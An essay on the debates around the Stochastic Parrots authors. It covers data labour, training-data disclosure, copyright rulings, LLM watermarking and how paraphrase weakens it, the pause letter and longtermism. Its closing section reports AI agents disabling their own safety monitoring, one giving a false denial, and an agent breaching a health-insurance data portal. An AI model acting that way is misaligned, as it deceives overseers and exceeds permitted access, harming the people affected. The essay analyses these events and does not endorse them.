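Richard, the data worker on Gebru's labour panel, had worked on ChatGPT and on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. His entry in DAIR's video archive links to the TIME article. The other speakers were Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, and Miceli, who leads a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin.

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli and her colleagues visited companies in Argentina and Bulgaria whose staff label images. In a project on car accidents, the client sent a document with step-by-step instructions and example pictures. Ali, who ran the project, chose the annotators, briefed them from the document and saw no need to ask the client for more. Eva, who also explained instructions to annotators, stressed the value of "alignment meetings", where they agreed on how to interpret the images. The client asked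 the researchers not to publish its labels because it regarded them as a strategic advantage.

By the end of this process, agreement between annotators mainly shows that they have learned the client's categories, and is only weak evidence that those categories are right. A biased label may therefore come from the client's categories rather than the annotator's personal prejudice.

Some standardisation is unavoidable, because a hate speech detector would learn very little from the labels if thirty people each used a private definition. The more serious problem is that annotators cannot easily challenge a definition and outsiders cannot see it. In the Kenyan project, for example, a worker labelling a story about a rape, in which the victim's consent later became ambiguous, asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The documents that Perrigo saw contain no reply.

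Labelling is only part of data work. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe workers who record their voices or photograph their families and homes to supply new data, and others in Madagascar who watched the feeds from supposedly AI-powered cameras. They also treat rating ChatGPT's answers as unpaid work. This stretches the term, since a rating takes a second and nobody relies on it for income.

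Williams and Miceli make a better argument about wages. American contractors earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, and the two reject the reply that less than $2 is fair in Kenya. They want pay to reflect the nature of the work and the value it generates, wherever the worker lives. The Kenyan rate was poor even by local standards. The most junior labellers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, less than the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, even though they spent their days reading about torture. The minimum is presumably before tax, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

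### Kenyan data workers in 2026

Kenyan workers have since founded the Data Labelers Association, which had 800 members when AFP reported on it. Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, described zooming in on dead people's wounds to outline them for an AI system, without any mental health support. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, labelled pornography for eight hours a day, then worked a second job writing messages for sex chatbots that were supposedly AI. He said in 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* in March 2026 that he had developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. The association wants better pay, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements.

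404 Media reports that data labellers often earn just a few dollars a day. Sama's workers took home about $12 for a nine-hour shift, at $1.32 an hour, so there is no sign here that pay has improved. The comparison is rough, because Sama paid monthly salaries while many labellers now take tasks from online platforms. The recent evidence is also testimony, mostly from people who organise workers, so it shows that bad conditions persist but not how common they are.

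Joan Kinyua, the association's president, told the AI Now Institute that people work up to eighteen hours a day, and that some have worked a full month without pay and had nobody to complain to. She also said that a 2024 Kenyan law lets workers sue only the outsourcing firm, not the large technology companies. In an earlier case, Meta had argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024. If Kinyua is right about the new law, it takes away much of what workers won in that case. She has found publicity more effective than the courts, and advises workers to name the client.

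Miceli has since helped develop the Data Workers' Inquiry, a DAIR project in which workers investigate their own workplaces. Tech Policy Press' *Data Workers in Their Own Voices* describes it as community-based research. The project should help with a weakness of the TIME investigation, which depended on a journalist finding four people willing to talk.

### Secrecy about training data

OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, the computing power used to train it or how the dataset was built. The company cited competition and safety as reasons in its technical report. At the event, Bender objected to the safety justification and asked for openness about the sources of training data.

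Disclosure would let outsiders look for the gaps and biases that the 2021 paper described. It would also help them check whether a test's questions were in a model's training data, and let writers learn whether a company had used their work. But a company that has spent heavily on selecting data does not want to give the results to its rivals. Detailed disclosure could also help someone build a dangerous model, and an attacker who knew which websites a developer collects could plant text there.

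The safety argument is reasonable for a full recipe, but it is a weak reason to withhold a list of the main sources. Nobody could rebuild GPT-4 just by knowing that OpenAI had used Wikipedia and a certain collection of books. Companies also have a motive they seldom mention, since potential plaintiffs could use a list of sources to work out whom to sue.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by volume. A novelist can learn from such a summary that a developer used a large library of books, but not whether it included her novel.

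California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to describe their datasets in general terms, including whether they contain copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forced companies to give away trade secrets. Both laws require more disclosure than OpenAI provided for GPT-4, but much less documentation than the 2021 paper recommended.

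### "Data theft" in court

The labour panel also accused developers of "data theft" in its title. Courts have treated this as a copyright question, and several ruled on it in 2025.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, and he held that building a permanent library from them was not fair use. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works, in a settlement that sets no precedent. The ruling did not decide whether reproducing books for users would be fair use, because the authors had not alleged that Claude did this with theirs.

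Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he thought that training on books without permission would often be illegal because large numbers of AI-generated books could destroy the market for the originals. The thirteen authors lost because they had produced too little evidence of such harm. In February 2025 another judge had rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, but Ross had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool that did not generate text.

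European courts disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. A week after that ruling, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this counted as copying.

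"Theft" is a fair word for the pirate libraries, at least in ordinary speech. It is a much more doubtful word for training itself, which two American judges allowed on the facts before them. Their rulings don't settle whether developers ought to pay the writers whose work makes their products possible.

### Marking synthetic text

McMillan-Major wanted watermarks to make synthetic text "more perceptible to the average person". Two months before the event, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues had published a watermarking method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). They cited the 2021 paper when giving reasons why people need to detect machine-written text.

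Their method works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes in. Before each new token, a secret rule uses the previous token to pick a random part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as a "green list". The program then raises the scores of the green tokens. The setting Kirchenbauer's group used multiplies a green token's odds by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" were equally likely and only "grey" was green, the probability of "grey" would rise from 50% to 88%. The list changes at every step, so the program doesn't always favour the same words and readers notice nothing.

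To check a text, someone who knows the rule reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on each list, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In one example of 36 tokens, a person who didn't know the rule would use about 9 green ones by chance. The watermarked text had 28, about 7.3 standard deviations above that. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of such a result by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion. They suggest a threshold of 4 standard deviations, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts.

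Paraphrasing weakens the mark. If a rewrite left only 14 green tokens among the 36, the score would drop to 1.9, which is too low for the checker to conclude anything. The mark is more robust in long texts. A simpler version of the scheme uses only green tokens, which make up half the vocabulary at each step. If an attacker who knew the rule changed 200 of 1,000 tokens as damagingly as possible, the score would still be 6.3.

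The detector also has trouble with predictable text. After "Barack", the model will almost certainly write "Obama", whichever list the name is on. In a test, the detector caught 98.4% of 200-token passages, and the misses typically involved text that the model had memorised from human writers.

Similar watermarks are now widely used, mainly because of the AI Act. Developers must mark generated text in a machine-readable way, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December for older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A voluntary code sets out how to comply, which includes watermarking any text of 200 tokens or more, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU, though its own tests showed that editing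 can weaken the mark, as Southern reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026).

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several words would be suitable, this method chooses between them using a number derived from a secret key instead of a random one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) acknowledges that detection works badly on short passages, that facts and code leave little room for a mark, and that a complete rewrite removes it. A positive result also doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

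Outsiders have had trouble confirming that the watermark is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published test that needs no key on a Claude model that Anthropic describes as watermarked, and found nothing in any of ten initial set-ups. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly enough to make the planned verdict inconclusive. The watermark may still be there, since Desyatirikov also built a watermarked model that the published test could not detect. The public therefore depends on the companies for detection. Anthropic promised a detection service "soon" in August, but Desyatirikov had no access to one for the audit.

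An invisible mark also does little to help McMillan-Major's average person. The AI Act separately requires visible labels on deepfakes and on generated text about matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for. Stan points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) that an article written entirely by AI can therefore appear without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread may carry a watermark. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect. The unlabelled article is the bigger problem, because the labels are meant for its readers.

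### The call to action

The event's last panel discussed what people could do about misused language models and image generators, and its three speakers came from different campaigns. Steven Zapata, an illustrator, had argued in a 2022 video, *The End of Art*, that companies had trained image generators on artists' work without permission and were now using them to compete with those artists. A rule requiring consent would have met his complaint. European law instead lets companies mine published work unless its owner objects, so artists have to know who is collecting it. Developers that sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose models promise to publish information about their web crawlers, the programs that gather pages (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026). Zapata would still have to opt out, and doing so now would not remove his drawings from models already trained on them.

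Sarah Andrew's organisation, Avaaz, had concentrated on regulation. It campaigned for the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It also wanted platforms to send corrections to everyone who had seen a false story. Such corrections need a record of who saw what. Social networks keep one, but a chatbot may give each user a different false answer that nobody else sees.

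Nanjala Nyabola had led a project to translate the main terms of digital rights into Kiswahili, so that East Africans could discuss surveillance or data protection without switching to English. This remedy is modest compared with a $1.5 billion settlement, but it doesn't require an AI company's cooperation.

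## The authors' reply to the pause letter and to longtermism

The Future of Life Institute also called for watermarking in its pause letter, and cited the 2021 paper in support of the letter. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell agreed about watermarking but objected to most of the rest.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write common safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability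 for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute, but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said Musk had no role in the drafting, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

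The signatories asked whether people should automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood the media with propaganda. Propaganda and job losses don't require an artificial mind, so it is wrong to describe the letter as concerned only with science fiction.

The pause letter's opening sentence states that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and the 2021 paper is the first of twelve works cited in its note. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" Gebru said, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. Tegmark told Reuters that a citation "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter.

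This defence doesn't work, because they would not endorse the sentence itself. Their paper describes risks from systems that, in their view, have no understanding. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the same note, had a similar complaint. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which she wrote with Bucknall, argued that existing AI could worsen other existential risks. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so.

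### The authors' statement

In their reply of 31 March, the four authors argued in four steps:

1. The institute directs attention to imagined "powerful digital minds".
2. Such language makes AI systems seem more capable and more like persons than they are. People then trust the output too readily, and blame the machine for harms that its builders should answer for.
3. The preoccupation comes from longtermism, "a dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI systems already do. The authors list worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media that prop up existing power structures, and the concentration of power in fewer hands.
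4. Governments should therefore regulate what companies are doing now.

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says regulation should aim for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour. The authors wanted people always to know when they were looking at synthetic media, and wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce (Coldewey, 2023, in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*). They agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including "provenance and watermarking systems", but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

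The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both denied that the race to build larger models was inevitable, and both wanted developers held responsible for the harm they cause. But the letter made no specific demands about training data or the people who label it, and the Stochastic Parrots authors did not ask for a pause.

The authors were right that the institute, in writing of "digital minds", had assumed something it needed to show. They dispute that the laboratories are building minds at all. In its FAQs, the institute said that it knew of no law of nature that would prevent systems from matching the best people at almost any task, and admitted that it might be wrong about this. It then gave a better answer, that AI can be dangerous even if talk of such systems is hype. In 2022, researchers had shown that a program designed to find medicines could propose new chemical weapons,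 a danger that does not depend on the program having a mind. "Human-competitive" has also become accurate for AI in mathematics, whether or not the systems understand what they prove.

The complaint about responsibility is weaker, because the signatories asked companies to stop training, submit to audits and accept liability, which are all demands on builders. The authors were still right to worry that a reader might come away thinking of AI as an independent agent. It is unclear how much language that presents AI this way affects public debate, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that its causal role needs further study.

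Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's answer was to set a threshold for the amount of computation used in a training run. That is workable, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not have known where the threshold was. A verifiable pause would have needed some of the transparency that the authors were asking for.

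### Longtermism and its critics

Longtermists begin from fairly ordinary premises. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that future people matter morally, that there may be very many of them, and that people today can affect how well their lives go. Many supporters of climate policy accept all three, since much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to people not yet born.

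Longtermism is controversial because of how much weight it can give to future people. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that another 80 trillion will live if humanity does not die out. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves 8,000 living people in expectation (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability) and allows an expected 80 million future people to exist. If future lives count as much as present ones, the benefit to future people is ten thousand times larger.

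Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement before turning against it, objects that this reasoning could justify neglecting or even harming people alive today. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that longtermists rarely act like that. Large funders sympathetic to the view also pay for work that helps people now, and philosophers treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. Brennan is persuasive about what longtermists do, but less so about the theory, which needs some limit to keep the 80 million from always taking priority. Brennan concedes that a principled limit is difficult to find.

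"Ignores the actual harms" is therefore too strong as a description of longtermism, because a longtermist can treat the distant future as one priority among several. The charge better fits versions of the view in which the future nearly always comes first.

Gebru and Torres developed the criticism in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for seven movements or beliefs:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human beings;
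- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating "posthuman" minds;
- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman AI fairly soon;
- rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning;
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to do as much good as possible;
- longtermism.

Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, and the other six ideologies are closely connected to it through their history, members and funders. Gebru and Torres find eugenic attitudes throughout the group, including a preoccupation with IQ. They argue that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Believers expect AGI to bring either utopia or extinction, they argue, and companies that claim to protect humanity from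 it avoid responsibility for the systems they already sell.

Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AGI, but not why anyone founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. This historical claim is plausible. According to Torres, two of DeepMind's founders had long been involved in these circles and started the company because they thought superhuman AI would be a turning point in human history.

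Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared a programme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths. Both belong to the TESCREAL group as Gebru and Torres define it. The label may help an outsider understand what such people take for granted, but it doesn't indicate what they want governments to do.

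The origin of an idea also doesn't tell us whether it is true. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, introduced the statistical concept of correlation, which statisticians still use. If some people who fear AGI hold racist views, that is a good reason to distrust them on other matters and keep them from dominating policy, but it doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history. They argue that nobody can properly test a system intended for every purpose, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. A spreadsheet has no fixed purpose either, but its makers can specify the correct result of each function, whereas a chatbot's makers can't do that for every request. A reader who knows nothing about transhumanism could accept this argument, as could a signatory of the pause letter.

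### Fear of catastrophe without longtermism

The letter's signatories wrote about losing control of "our civilization" and did not appeal to trillions of unborn people. If that loss of control happened soon, people now alive would be among the victims. In the example above, reducing the risk by one in a million was already worth the lives of 8,000 living people.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. A 5% chance of extinction within the lifetime of people now alive would mean 400 million expected deaths among them. The researchers may be badly wrong, since nobody has a tested method for estimating such a probability. But even a 0.05% chance would justify great concern without counting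 future generations.

Longtermism matters most when the risk is tiny, because only the huge number of future people could then justify a large sacrifice. Brennan therefore seems right that the disagreement is mainly about the facts of how soon very capable AI will arrive and whether people will be able to control it. Torres, for example, rejects longtermism but, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which goes much further than the letter's six-month pause.

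### The evidence on distraction

In their third step, the authors also claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Others said the same. The editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, complained that the letter offered nothing against careless misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data (Fortune, 2023). This is an exaggeration, given the letter's demands for watermarks and liability, although it does offer artists little.

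The institute said that present and future risks were "not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and US action against misleading claims about AI. It has continued this kind of work, and in March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with it on protecting families from dangerous AI companion apps.

Distraction can affect the public, lawmakers or funders. The public is the easiest to study, but findings about one group are weak evidence about the others. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI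 was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. That many tests will produce some striking results by chance, so the P-values include a correction for this. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as significant.

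| Rating | Study | Change | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

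The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but when Study 3 repeated the question on a ten-point scale, the effect was not significant after correction. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, which participants in every group of Study 3 considered more likely than existential ones. The only result that looks like distraction is a 0.42-point drop in worry about immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3.

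The article's title is therefore a little too confident, since the finding in the text is only that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Participants also answered straight after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of coverage. People can remain just as worried about discrimination while newspapers and legislatures spend less time on it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Risto Uuk and colleagues (2025), is the best discussion for lawmakers. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not disinterested. They break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies that prefer to discuss the future, and politicians who legislate for it. They find little support for any of them.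 For instance, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth.

Swoboda and colleagues take their political evidence mainly from the United States. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In Europe, the rules on training data and watermarks took effect when the argument about extinction was most prominent. These examples show that present harms stayed on the political agenda. They can't show how much more lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.

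The critics' most concrete evidence is about money. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist groups spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He asked how much "oxygen" this takes up. The answer depends on what the fellows work on and who would otherwise have held their positions. Without that information, the figure is evidence that these groups have influence, but not that they draw attention from other issues.

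The AI Now Institute has since made a related argument, that the promise of AGI is "tilting the scales" in many debates about AI. This seems to merit more attention than the original claim, because a company that wants a new power line or a weaker copyright law can cite AGI's promised benefits, while the prospect of extinction would help its case much less.

### The dispute in 2026

By 2026, heads of the companies that the letter had asked to stop were also calling for slower development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him.

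In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

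These events support the institute on one point, its 2023 guess that the laboratories would themselves like a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors carried on. The events also make it harder to dismiss the fear of losing control as a fantasy of people who know little about the technology.

The authors can fairly answer that the companies are once again setting the terms. Bender and Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and of utopia are both forms of hype, and a chief executive who warns that a product is dangerously powerful is also advertising it. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress is better evidence. It would have required no licence for evaluators, let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise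 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the company had promised to rewrite the provision on state laws. Sacks is an awkward ally for the authors, however, because they want stricter regulation of AI companies, and a company can use the charge of regulatory capture against almost any rule.

OpenAI's disclosures about its own agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, bear on the dispute more directly. The incidents are far from extinction, but they show that the problem of control is no longer hypothetical. The company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In two others, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then produced a false denial, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says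 its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The 2023 signatories had warned of systems that their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control", and OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation for these two cases.

In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The institute can call this a loss of control, and the authors a present harm that a company should answer for, made worse by three months of silence. Both descriptions are correct, and rules on disclosure and liability would help with either.

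Mitchell had already argued against building such systems for reasons that do not depend on longtermism. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), she and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face concluded that the risks to people increase as users give an agent more control.
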